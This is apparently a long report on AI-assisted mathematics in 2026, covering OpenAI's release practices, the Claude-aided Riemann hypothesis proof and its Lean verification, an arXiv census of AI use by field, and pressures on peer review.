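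The group asked mathematicians for their views and received more than 600 replies. It published its recommendations on 29 September, a week before the release, as AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). The strictest recommendations apply to proofs that nobody yet understands.

| AGMAI's request | OpenAI's response in October |
|---|---|
| Name the model | Called it "an internal frontier model" |
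| Publish the prompts | Did so for ten results |
| Publish at least a summary of the model's reasoning | Did so for ten results |
| Give the time taken and estimated cost | Gave estimates in terms of ChatGPT Pro usage |
| Formalize proofs as far as possible | Formalized 300 main results and promised more |
| Say how many problems of comparable difficulty the model failed to solve | Gave a total of about 4,000 attempted problems |
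| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository and said it was exploring alternatives |
| Help pay for the work of understanding the results | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programs |
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Declined |

AGMAI also asked companies to explain how they chose the problems, which Wilton had found missing. This explanation and the count of comparable failures are the most useful items on the list for estimating headroom. With both, a mathematician could calculate a solve rate for, say, well-known problems in topology, which isn't possible from one total for 4,000 problems of unknown difficulty.

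OpenAI defended its continued testing by saying that evaluating internal models helps it develop tools for scientists. The group wanted OpenAI to stop because other researchers have no access to these models. Outsiders can check the proofs but cannot rerun the model on the same problems to measure its solve rate.

### The three results of 26 October

OpenAI changed its approach again three weeks later. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI announced three more results and described the model's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". It asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" who would organize groups to understand the results and advise on how to release them. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results*, notes that OpenAI acknowledged a drawback: its choice of shepherds affects who gets involved first.

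The physics result concerns the existence of certain quantum field theories, including the theory of the force that holds atomic nuclei together. The group working on it decided to write up the argument themselves before anyone released the model's version. OpenAI has checked the two mathematical results in Lean. One is a proof, in every dimension, of the local smoothing conjecture, which is about how waves spread out. This proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which says that a set containing a line segment of length 1 in every direction must have the same dimension as the space around it.

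The other disproves the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is to set *n* switches on or off to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three switches. Trying every setting takes 2*ⁿ* steps. Faster methods were known, but under the hypothesis the number of steps for any method would grow at least as fast as *cⁿ* for some fixed *c* above 1. The disproof means that for any such *c*, however close to 1, some algorithm takes fewer than *cⁿ* steps once *n* is large enough. It does not show that 3-SAT has an algorithm fast enough to be practical.

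Computer scientists had used the hypothesis to argue that the known algorithms for many other problems were close to the best possible. Those arguments no longer work, so how fast each of these problems can be solved is an open question again.

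## The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and what a proof leaves undone

OpenAI's October release is the best evidence on breadth, since its 372 problems came from most areas of mathematics. The best evidence on depth came six weeks later, on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude.

### What the hypothesis says

The hypothesis is about the zeta function. For any number *s* above 1, this is the sum

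ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2*ˢ* + 1/3*ˢ* + 1/4*ˢ* + …

The sum runs over all the whole numbers, but it also equals a product over the primes, in which each prime *p* contributes the factor 1 + 1/*pˢ* + 1/*p*²*ˢ* + …. Multiplying these factors together produces every term of the sum exactly once, because every whole number is a product of primes in only one way. The term for 12, for example, comes from 2² × 3. Results about the zeta function therefore give information about the primes.

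In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied the zeta function for complex numbers, which correspond to points in a plane. A number's "real part" is its horizontal position. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. It also equals zero at infinitely many other points, called the nontrivial zeros, whose real parts all lie between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that these real parts all equal 1/2.

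The zeros control how irregular the primes are. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes the primes as behaving almost as if each whole number *x* had an independent 1/ln *x* chance of being prime. Under the hypothesis, the number of primes up to *n* never differs from the estimate this gives by much more than the square root of *n*, about the error expected from chance. There are 37,607,912,018 primes up to a trillion, and the estimate is too high by only 38,263, compared with a square root of a million. If some zero had a real part of 0.9, the errors would eventually reach about *n*^0.9, which is far larger.

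### Why it seemed out of reach

The hypothesis was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for each of them since 2000. It was difficult partly because nobody knew what kind of argument might work. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, quotes a March interview in which Tao said that a proof would almost certainly need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two areas that had seemed unrelated.

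Most forecasts put a proof years away. Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. One week before the proof, forecasters still expected a solution in 2035, according to the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

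### From 7/8 to 1/2

Until the autumn of 2026, mathematicians could not rule out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1. A preprint by OpenAI, dated 30 September and included in the October release, proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. *The Waring-Goldbach problem in short intervals under the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that any fixed limit below 1 counts as a "quasi-Riemann hypothesis". Such a limit excludes zeros from part of the strip but doesn't locate the remaining ones.

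A limit of 7/8 allows errors of roughly *n*^(7/8) in estimates of the number of primes up to *n*. For a trillion, the error is about 32 billion, almost as many as the primes themselves, so the estimate is of little use. But for *n* = 10⁸⁰ the error is around 10⁷⁰, compared with 5 × 10⁷⁷ primes, or about one part in 50 million. Many theorems need only an error of *n* to some fixed power below 1. Aaronson believes the 7/8 result already had most of the full hypothesis's consequences for number theory, so the final step was remarkable mainly for its difficulty.

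### The argument in outline

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, divides the proof into three steps. The first gives an upper bound for certain weighted sums over primes, which holds at every point from *Y* to *Y*^(3/2) for arbitrarily large *Y*. In the second step, a zero with real part above 1/2 would push one of these sums over its bound somewhere in such a range, so no such zero exists. The third step uses the symmetry of the zeros about 1/2. A zero with real part 0.3 would have a partner with real part 0.7, so there are none to the left of 1/2 either.

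The second and third steps use well-understood methods, and nearly all the difficulty is in the first. Alpöge describes his argument as a descendant of Stepanov's method, which proves an analogue of the hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. Stepanov's method puts an upper limit on the number of points on a curve by finding a polynomial that has a repeated zero at each point. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a fivefold zero at every point, there are at most 20 points.

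Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart of a repeated zero, so Alpöge and Claude imitated one with theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested chaining about √*X* lifts for a sum over the numbers up to *X*, or about 1,000 lifts for a sum up to a million. Alpöge wrote that this idea alone would make mathematicians fall out of their chairs.

In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) noted that, on a very early look, the proof seemed to use the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a set of conjectures and theorems linking number theory to symmetric functions. If so, the proof probably makes the new connection that he had thought might be necessary. It is hard to judge whether the proof also contains a new type of mathematics before people understand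 it.

### Seventeen million lines of Lean

Alpöge published a four-page note and a Lean archive, but no paper. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) reports that the archive contains 175,187 files and 17,374,215 lines. The archive's five main theorems cover the Riemann hypothesis and the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, ….

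Volunteers began checking the archive within hours. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that every file compiled and that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Two independent kernels accepted the whole proof, nanoda in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads and con-leche in just over three minutes on 64.

On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two tools confirmed that the theorem exactly matches the statement of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, which experts had vetted long before anyone had a proof. The proof also passed two checkers whose own reliability has been formally proved, so it is very unlikely to have passed because of a flaw in Lean's logic. A referee might have needed years to read an argument of this length.

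On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, published a much shorter version of the archive, with about 76,000 lines, and a more readable one of about 300,000. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the 76,000-line version proves the same five theorems and passed every check the next day.

The original length was therefore a poor measure of the proof's depth. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that the final argument used only 6.6% of the original code. The rest built the tools that argument needed, including established theories that had never been in Mathlib. Volunteers who deleted unused code could remove only about 8%, and their version never compiled, so shortening the code by a factor of more than 200 required rewriting the proof.

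### What Alpöge contributed

The Riemann proof took much more guidance than OpenAI's October results, which mostly came from a single prompt each. Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October, the day of OpenAI's release, to 16 November. He recognized that an argument in that release about Siegel zeros, which are hypothetical zeros very close to 1, was Stepanov's method without the repeated zeros. He says he then steered the work towards a setting that resembled a simpler problem he and Claude had already solved. Near the end, Claude "far outpaced" him in areas where he says he has little expertise.

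The proof is therefore not autonomous. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* judged that it seems to have needed an expert guide, unlike other recent AI results. Anthropic had earlier asked Claude to resolve the hypothesis, and Claude found only a lesser result about the zeta function. This suggests that asking alone was not enough at the time, but the model used for the proof may have been stronger, and nobody has published a test of that model without Alpöge.

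The human contribution matters for headroom because few people could have made it. Alpöge had planned since he was a student to work on this problem, and had tried to learn every tool that might be relevant. If other problems this deep need guides with similar preparation, the number of such people will limit how many of them AI can solve.

### Other deep results of 2026, and their costs

Alpöge was also responsible for the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerns when one polynomial map can undo another, as (*x*, *y*) → (*x* − *y*², *y*) undoes (*x*, *y*) → (*x* + *y*², *y*). The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches space near each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, some polynomial map undoes the original one. A counterexample has a constant nonzero determinant but sends two different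 points to the same place, so a verifier can confirm it easily. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, dates Alpöge's counterexample to 20 July and considers counterexample search the part of mathematics best suited to machines.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Millennium problem asks whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can develop a singularity, a point where the solution breaks down. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a solution on 8 September, hours after the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster described related work with Alpöge. OpenAI's model proved that a singularity can form when a smooth external force acts on the fluid. OpenAI formalized the 166-page paper in 17 hours. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimates that doing this by hand would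 have taken 132,800 hours of work.

Buckmaster and Alpöge's September results also involved a smooth force. Tao (2026) explained that their method adds small ripples to a flow, which amplifies them until they dominate and can amplify the next, finer ripples. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result with no external force. For this proof, a computer finds an approximate solution that repeats its pattern at smaller and smaller scales, and a rigorous argument shows that an exact solution lies close to it.

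The costs of most of these results are unknown. OpenAI spent millions on the Navier–Stokes problem, according to an earlier Understanding AI article that Williams links to. Writing the Riemann proof's 17.4 million lines of Lean code would have cost about $400,000 at list prices if each line cost as much as in Anthropic's Fermat project. This estimate excludes the cost of finding the argument.

| Result | Approximate cost per solution |
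|---|---|
| A First Proof lemma (GPT-6 Astra, October) | $5 |
| An obscure OEIS conjecture | $127 |
| A full solution in OpenAI's October release | $1,700 to $17,000 |
| An important Erdős problem (official run) | $10,000 |
| The Riemann proof, Lean code only | $400,000 |
| The Navier–Stokes problem | Millions |

The first four figures include failed attempts, but the Riemann estimate does not. The Navier–Stokes solution cost at least 100 times as much as a typical full solution in the October release. A large company can afford this for a famous problem but is unlikely to spend that much on each of thousands of less famous ones. At these prices, the headroom on the deepest problems depends on what sponsors will pay for as well as on what AI can do.

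### The search for a human account

When Alpöge released the proof, nobody could explain all of it. Maier (2026) reported in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that even Alpöge could not. He and Claude had drafted a version in ordinary prose, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he judged it unfit to post. His four-page note didn't help much. One expert told Quanta Magazine that it "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously.

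Tao ranked the three main results announced on 20 November by how "digested" they were. The most digested was a readable proof by Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu that singularities form in the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. The Navier–Stokes paper was second, with a clear strategy but a text that still needed work, and the Riemann proof was last.

Mathematicians have since made progress. By 22 November Rubinstein had used three AI systems to write a 265-page working guide in the style of classical number theory. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to 13 statements, none of which it proves outright. On 1 December hundreds of people came to the number theorist Jack Thorne's Cambridge talk on the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. A day later, *The Riemann Hypothesis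 for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation that assumes the remaining arithmetic bound.

Rubinstein and Holtz both leave the first step, which is the hardest part, unproved. In early December, then, people could read why the first step implies the hypothesis, but there was no complete readable account of why that step is true. Anyone who wants the missing argument has to extract it from the Lean code. Jay estimates that the compact version would fill just under 1,300 pages at the ratio of lines to pages in Alpöge's unpublished draft.

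A human-written alternative is not close either. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil released a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that a specialist had been reading the draft for months. Within about eight hours of its release, several readers had used AI models to find problems in it.

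### Whether understanding is the real product

Collas argues that the product of mathematical work is human understanding, and that theorems and proofs are only the residue. Machines can now produce theorems and proofs easily, but in his view they have no part in the work that makes those results valuable. That work includes choosing definitions, judging which questions matter and rebuilding an idea in each new reader's mind. He wrote this in August, before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs, but his argument doesn't depend on how hard the theorems are to prove.

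In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) make a related distinction between answers and solutions. A machine can check a logical proof, while an intelligible proof shows people why the theorem is true in terms they can use elsewhere. In the past a proof was usually both, because nobody could write a very complicated logical proof without grasping the main ideas. AI can now produce a logical proof that isn't intelligible. De Toffoli and Duede therefore regard OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result as an answer to a problem that still lacks a full solution.

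An answer without understanding may even do harm. Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) warned that an AI-generated solution could spoil the Navier–Stokes problem as a source of further advances. Proving that a singularity can form would hardly change how engineers or weather forecasters model fluids. Much of the problem's value was in the methods people would develop while trying to solve it, and people may stop trying once they know the answer.

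The best reply to these arguments is that a correct answer can be useful before anyone understands it. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, says mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". The proof made all of these unconditional at once. Likewise, the main theorem of the Waring–Goldbach paper, about sums of powers of primes, no longer depends on the generalized hypothesis, although the published version still states that assumption. Collas also defines understanding as human understanding, so on his terms no AI system could finish the work, however well it explained a proof.

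The opposing view is that AI will explain mathematics as well as prove theorems. Some evidence already supports this. Claude helped Sernau's team turn code with almost no comments into a documented version, and AI systems helped Rubinstein write 265 pages in two days. At a more elementary level, *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026) presents an interactive introduction that Claude Fable 5.2 wrote at Dunn's request. In *An experimental AI-math challenge* (2026), Tao invited people to use AI to explore arguments against Siegel zeros, in order to improve human understanding rather than replace it. His worry about Navier–Stokes is therefore compatible with optimism about AI as a guide.

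The best reply to this view is that the explanations so far stop where the proof becomes hard. First Proof's referees had noticed a similar habit of rushing through the crucial step. No program can check whether an explanation illuminates, so AI developers can't train for illuminating explanations as easily as for correct proofs.

A formal proof doesn't guarantee that the accompanying explanation is right. According to Torres's summary, a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that OpenAI's Lean proof of the Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to its written one. The theorem is still proved, but the written argument has to be checked separately. People would still have to read even a perfect explanation, and Aaronson expects them to take years to distill the Riemann proof.

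Given these replies, both sides could be partly right. Much of what mathematicians want is understanding, and a proof can leave most of that still to be gained. If AI can do some of the explaining, the headroom is larger than a count of open problems suggests. A fair test would be whether mathematicians who learn the Riemann argument from AI-written accounts can use it to prove something new. If they can, AI can do explanatory work, and every result in the October release still needs some.

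### What one success shows about difficulty

The Riemann proof is strong evidence that a problem's reputation for difficulty doesn't put it out of reach. People had failed to prove the hypothesis for 167 years, and AI systems went from no fixed limit on the zeros to a full proof in less than two months. Companies can choose which successes to announce, but nobody chose the Riemann hypothesis as a milestone because it looked easy for AI. Yudkowsky points out that people had named it in advance, more often than any other problem, as a warning sign of advanced AI.

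However, choosing the problem in advance doesn't remove all selection. Alpöge began the final effort when he saw an opening in OpenAI's results, and he knew the relevant mathematics unusually well. Other deep problems may lack such an opening or someone with that expertise. The public also doesn't know how many attempts on them have failed or what those attempts cost.

The Millennium problems are a better sample than the Riemann hypothesis alone, because a committee fixed the list in 2000. Six were open at the start of 2026, and AI helped solve at least two of them that year. If the six were a random sample of deep problems and AI helped solve exactly two, the 95% confidence interval for the solve rate would be 4% to 78%. That range is consistent with AI solving most of the famous problems within a few years, and also with it solving very few more. P versus NP asks whether every problem whose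 solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Aaronson now considers it the hardest challenge left among the problems people have cared about.

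## Where mathematicians use AI: a census of arXiv papers by field

AI companies and their collaborators solved most of the famous problems of 2026, but famous problems are a tiny part of mathematics. That summer, mathematicians posted more than 6,000 papers a month on arXiv, mostly on questions that few non-specialists would recognize. How often AI contributes to these papers shows how much of the headroom ordinary researchers have begun to use.

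### How the census worked

In *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, Jiashun Jin, Zheng Tracy Ke and Bingcheng Sui tried to measure where mathematicians use AI. They downloaded all 32,944 papers posted on arXiv between 1 March and 20 August 2026 with a primary or secondary mathematics category. GPT-5.6 Terra read each paper and recorded whether the authors said they had used AI, and for what. It had to support every answer with a word-for-word quotation. It read only the beginning and end of the 1,007 longest papers.

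Jin and colleagues call a use "substantive" if AI helped to construct a proof, formulate a problem, formalize or verify an argument, or do other research work. Editing, coding and literature searches are "non-substantive". The model detected some AI use in 3,575 papers (10.9%) and substantive use in 1,712 (5.2%). Among the papers with substantive use, 1,225 used AI for proofs, 427 for formalization or verification, and only 146 for formulating problems, which suggests that people still come up with most of the questions.

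Human checking of these labels is unfinished. A keyword search found about 5,000 papers that mention an AI model by name, and more than ten volunteers are filling in the questionnaire by hand for a sample of them. Even if all 5,000 disclosed AI use, counting the missed disclosures would raise the share only from 11% to 15%. Undisclosed AI use is a bigger problem, because it can't be reliably detected from the text.

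### From 1% to 14% in five months

Substantive use rose from 1.39% of papers in March to 4.14% in June and 14.09% in the first 20 days of August. Some of this rise may reflect better disclosure. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, published on 2 June, asks mathematicians to disclose their use of AI, and thousands have signed it. But better disclosure alone should have raised the figures for all kinds of use by about the same factor. Substantive use rose tenfold, while non-substantive use rose a little over fourfold, from 4.2% to 18.1%. Mathematicians were therefore very probably using AI for more of the mathematics itself. A few enthusiasts can't account for the rise, since 84% of the 2,764 people named on papers with substantive use appear on only one such paper.

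Other counts support the trend, though they define use differently.

| Count | Period | Any disclosed use | Narrower measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | 1–20 August | 24% | 14%, substantive use |
| Epoch AI | August | 25% | 6%, substantial research contribution |
| De Bie, two fields | 14–18 September | 40% | 35%, use for the mathematics |
| Epoch AI | Late November | About half | |

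Epoch AI maintains a tracker that uses AI models to analyze the full text of preprints that mention AI. Abrishami (2026) used its data in *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* to show that the share had risen from 4% in April. Epoch AI and Jin and colleagues report similar August figures for any disclosed use, but their narrower measures differ by more than a factor of two. One difference is that Jin and colleagues count AI use as substantive even if it only formalized a finished proof, while Epoch AI looks for papers that credit AI with a substantial contribution to the research, which such a paper may not do. This difference can't explain the whole gap, because removing every August paper that used AI for formalization or verification would still leave 10%. Epoch AI's standard must also exclude some help with proofs.

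On 24 November, Quanta Magazine, citing the tracker, reported that about half of new mathematics papers disclose AI contributions. The comparable figure for August is 25%. If the mix of uses has stayed the same since then, the share of new papers with substantive use by the census's definition would have risen from 14% to about 29%, and the share crediting AI with a substantial contribution by Epoch AI's definition would have risen from 6% to about 12%.

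The September count is the only one in the table made by hand. De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, opened all 152 papers that appeared in one week in classical analysis and representation theory, including those cross-listed from other categories. In 53 papers the authors reported using AI for the mathematics, in eight they reported only other uses, and in six they reported using none. The other 85 (56%) had no statement. Even if every statement is truthful, the share that used AI for the mathematics could be anywhere from 35% to 91%.

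### Which fields use AI most

The census also gives results by primary arXiv category. These are nine of the 31 fields.

| Field | Papers | Any disclosed use | Substantive use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric geometry | 305 | 23.6% | 13.11% |
| Combinatorics | 3,382 | 20.3% | 11.74% |
| Number theory | 1,698 | 12.7% | 7.95% |
| Algebraic geometry | 1,462 | 9.8% | 6.50% |
| Probability | 1,712 | 11.0% | 6.43% |
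| Optimization and control | 2,554 | 8.8% | 2.86% |
| Partial differential equations | 3,035 | 5.5% | 2.21% |
| Numerical analysis | 2,195 | 8.3% | 1.91% |
| Dynamical systems | 1,166 | 5.9% | 1.89% |

Metric geometry ranks first, but it had only 40 papers with substantive AI use, so its lead over combinatorics could easily be due to chance. The gap between these two fields and the bottom of the table is far too large for chance to explain.

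Jin and colleagues say their data can't establish why fields differ, but the data count against some explanations, including differences in formal coverage in Lean. Formal Conjectures has few statements in algebraic geometry, probability or partial differential equations, so if coverage mattered much, all three fields should have low rates of AI use. Instead, algebraic geometry and probability have about three times the rate of partial differential equations. The share of substantive-use papers that involved formalization or verification is also similar in combinatorics, metric geometry and partial differential equations, at about one in four. Most authors write their proofs in ordinary prose, so gaps in Mathlib don't prevent them from using AI.

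Algebraic geometry requires long study, yet its rate is above the average for all papers, which is evidence against another possible explanation, that AI is less useful in such fields. The long study may even be a reason to use AI. Understanding AI found that the use mathematicians mentioned most often was learning about techniques from unfamiliar areas. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis, said that this used to mean reading a 500-page textbook without knowing whether it would help. Authors might report such help as a literature search, or not at all, so the census probably understates the effect of this help on research.

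Differences in disclosure habits could explain much of the difference between fields, but probably not all of it. If researchers in partial differential equations used AI as combinatorialists do but mentioned it less often, fewer of their papers would disclose AI use, but the mix of uses among those papers should be similar. Yet 58% of the disclosing papers in combinatorics report substantive use, compared with 40% in partial differential equations and 23% in numerical analysis. Disclosure habits could explain the whole difference only if researchers in some fields are especially reluctant to admit that AI helped with the mathematics.

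The best remaining explanation seems to be the kind of problem each field works on. Combinatorics, number theory and algebraic geometry supplied most of the conjectures that Jenne and colleagues found in new papers, and all three have above-average rates of substantive use. Researchers in optimization, numerical analysis and partial differential equations state fewer conjectures and use AI less. Asking an AI whether a precise claim is true is easier than asking it for a better way to model a fluid. Papers with substantive use are also about 11% shorter than the average paper, perhaps because many of them answer a single focused question. Probability doesn't fit the pattern well, with relatively few conjectures but a fairly high rate of use.

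### If every field were like combinatorics

A simple calculation shows how much the differences between fields matter. In combinatorics, 397 of 3,382 papers had substantive use, or 11.74%. At that rate, the whole census would have included

32,944 × 0.1174 ≈ 3,870 papers with substantive use.

The actual number was 1,712, so about 2,160 more papers would have used AI substantively.

These extra papers represent room for adoption, not a measure of what AI can do. Because the census doesn't record attempts, a low rate could mean that models failed at a field's problems, that few people tried using them, or that people succeeded and didn't say so. The census also counts a paper in which AI proved one small lemma the same as one in which AI solved a famous problem.

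AI use can also rise above combinatorics' rate. By August the average across all of mathematics was 14.09%, higher than combinatorics' average for the whole period, so mathematicians as a group had used up the room in this example within six months. AI seems able to contribute in the low-use fields too. OpenAI's October results included a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which is about how waves spread, and Armstrong used AI that autumn to help formalize results on partial differential equations. Both came after the census ended, so the models available in the spring may have been less useful in these fields.

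### What happened to 717 open problems

The papers with substantive use contain 717 records of named open problems. GPT-5.6 Terra labeled the outcome of each.

| Outcome | Records |
|---|---|
| Proved | 329 |
| Disproved | 181 |
| Partially resolved | 93 |
| Still open | 103 |
| Unclear | 11 |

The 510 proofs and disproofs make up 71% of the records, but this is not a solve rate, because people seldom write papers about problems on which they made no progress. The labels come from the papers' own descriptions, and nobody checked the mathematics for the census. A record shows only that a paper used AI substantively and discussed a problem, not that AI solved the problem.

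Jin and colleagues list the 50 oldest problems marked as fully resolved, and the list has some errors. Its first entry is the Ramanujan–Nagell theorem, that 2*ⁿ* − 7 is a perfect square only when *n* is 3, 4, 5, 7 or 15. Srinivasa Ramanujan conjectured this in 1913 and Trygve Nagell proved it in 1948, so the 2026 paper listed as resolving it presumably formalizes or re-proves a known theorem. The list also includes Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, another established result. The sum-product conjecture appears twice, and one paper on primitive sets accounts for three entries.

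Many of the other entries do seem to be new solutions to old questions. Of the 329 problems with a known date, 92 are from before 2000. AI therefore probably helped to solve hundreds of distinct open problems in these months, though well under 510 if errors like these are common.

### Who will read the papers

Papers produced with AI's help add to referees' reading. William Kretschmer, a computer scientist who helped select papers for SODA 2027, a leading algorithms conference, reports in *On AI Disclosures* (2026) that the conference received about 50% more submissions than expected. The excess was about a third of all submissions, equivalent to 14 of the 42 that Kretschmer had to review. At least 12 of the 42 were low-quality papers that relied heavily on AI, so such papers could explain most of the increase.

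Half of the 12 papers were easy to reject, but the others took more work. One received good scores from experts who had read its polished opening pages and hadn't noticed that the later proofs were empty. Another came from people who admitted that they had never read it. They had submitted it to find out whether an AI-written paper could get past referees, and they planned to train their model on the referees' comments.

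The Leiden Declaration, which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, warned in June of this pressure on review. It describes AI-generated arguments, including misformalized ones, that are wrong but hard to distinguish from correct proofs. It also asks mathematicians to keep credit and responsibility with people. A human author can be embarrassed by a mistake and answer questions about a proof, which gives referees some reason to trust the paper before they read it.

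Publishers have begun to respond. De Bie reports that Springer will require AI statements with all new submissions by the end of 2026. According to The Aperiodical, arXiv bans authors for one year if a paper contains clear evidence that they didn't check AI output. After the ban, a reputable peer-reviewed venue must accept their papers before arXiv will. Such rules may discourage the worst papers, but they depend on enforcement. SODA already required disclosure, but Kretschmer found its policy so vague that it was almost useless. Authors who broke it rarely faced any consequences.

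Each paper on Hexagon, a new preprint server, names a person who takes responsibility for it and carries labels for how much of the text AI wrote and how much of the content a human understands. The server does no peer review, and its moderators don't judge whether papers are correct. The label for human understanding is unusual and could help estimate headroom, because it would let someone count the results that nobody has yet understood. But contributors choose their own labels, so the count would depend on how accurately they label their papers.

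None of these measures gives mathematicians more time to read, but two new forums are meant to help organize the time they have. *ProofForum* (Trombetti, 2026) proposes a site where mathematicians can examine, correct and eventually validate AI-generated results. MathHelm (2026) hosts discussion of AI-generated papers such as the 722 manuscripts OpenAI released in October, which alone would need 1,444 referee reports at two per manuscript.

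AI can do part of a referee's work. In the census, the number of papers that used AI for formalization or verification rose from 23 in March to 164 in the first 20 days of August. The number that used it to construct proofs rose slightly faster, from 50 to 445. As formalization gets easier, referees should be able to spend less time checking correctness. Lean can't judge what a theorem means or whether it matters, so that judgment looks like the more lasting limit.

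Tao's worry that an early answer could spoil the Navier–Stokes problem also applies to lesser-known problems, which AI may solve before the research projects around them have matured. Students have the most to lose because a doctoral project needs a problem that lasts for years. The Leiden Declaration warns that AI's effects often fall hardest on students and other early-career mathematicians.

An early answer doesn't always end a project. The unit distance disproof soon helped mathematicians with the sum-product conjecture. But the unit distance problem was famous, and leading specialists studied the disproof closely. Most of the hundreds of AI-assisted solutions in the census will get much less attention, so they are less likely to lead to new results.

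## What mathematics implies for forecasts of AI-driven science

The share of mathematics papers with substantive AI use rose tenfold between March and August 2026. If other sciences are only a year or two behind, AI could soon speed up work on medicines, materials and energy too. But mathematics may have been unusually easy to automate. If so, its record is a poor guide to those fields.

### Why success might or might not transfer

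Most of the systems behind the 2026 results were general language models. People also use GPT-6 Astra, which proved the Erdős–Sós conjecture, for programming and office work. If a model needs little specialized training to do research in mathematics, it may need little to do research in other fields. Long proofs also require sustained accuracy, because one bad inference can ruin pages of work. According to *AI Math Reasoning* (2026), a summary of an OpenAI podcast, OpenAI researchers Sébastien Bubeck and Ernest Ryu consider mathematics a good test of reasoning for this reason and think progress in it can carry over into research tools. A model that can keep a long proof free of errors may be able to do the same with a long program or data analysis.

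The argument against expecting AI progress in mathematics to carry over to other sciences is that mathematics has three advantages most of them lack. A computer can check many answers with very little computation, so developers can train models on huge numbers of problems and a search can discard its bad attempts. The questions are exact. Mathematics also doesn't require experiments, whereas testing whether a drug slows a disease requires a trial that may last years, whichever system proposed the drug.

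Both sides can agree that AI will do well at calculations and proofs in any field, but they disagree about research in which the questions are vague or the checks are slow. One way to test this is to measure how well the leading models do as questions become vaguer and checks slower.

| Task | Exact question | Cheap automatic check | No experiment needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical physics calculations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
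| Protein design | Yes | No | No |
| Research work at Epoch AI | Often not | No | Mostly |

Results should hold up fairly well in all three rows if general reasoning ability explains the success in mathematics, but be much worse in the last two if the advantages explain it. The comparison is rough because the tasks also differ in difficulty. A cleaner test would give one model questions from several fields that take specialists about equally long, with the same budget for each.

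### Theoretical physics

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished problems from specialists in areas from fluid flow to quantum gravity, each with an answer that is easy to check and hard to guess. GPT-6 Astra, with web access and ordinary software tools, got 49 right at an average cost of $2.33 per problem. A world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, and experts in neighboring specialties would take much longer. The team first thought the model had gotten several more problems wrong, but the errors turned out to be in the experts' own solutions.

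Each agent had only one attempt per problem. If the 50 problems were a random sample of similar problems, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-6 Astra's true solve rate would be 89% to 99.9%. The only problem it failed was to find a differential equation that produces a given curve. No other model solved that problem either.

The problems are novel but not important, because Chandra and colleagues advised contributors to publish any important results instead. They call these "turn-the-crank" problems, in which known techniques extend a known result. One problem starts from a paper about a black hole in five-dimensional spacetime and requires the corresponding result in four dimensions. One of that paper's authors needed about a day to adapt the calculation. Two weaker models failed because they kept the five-dimensional formulas.

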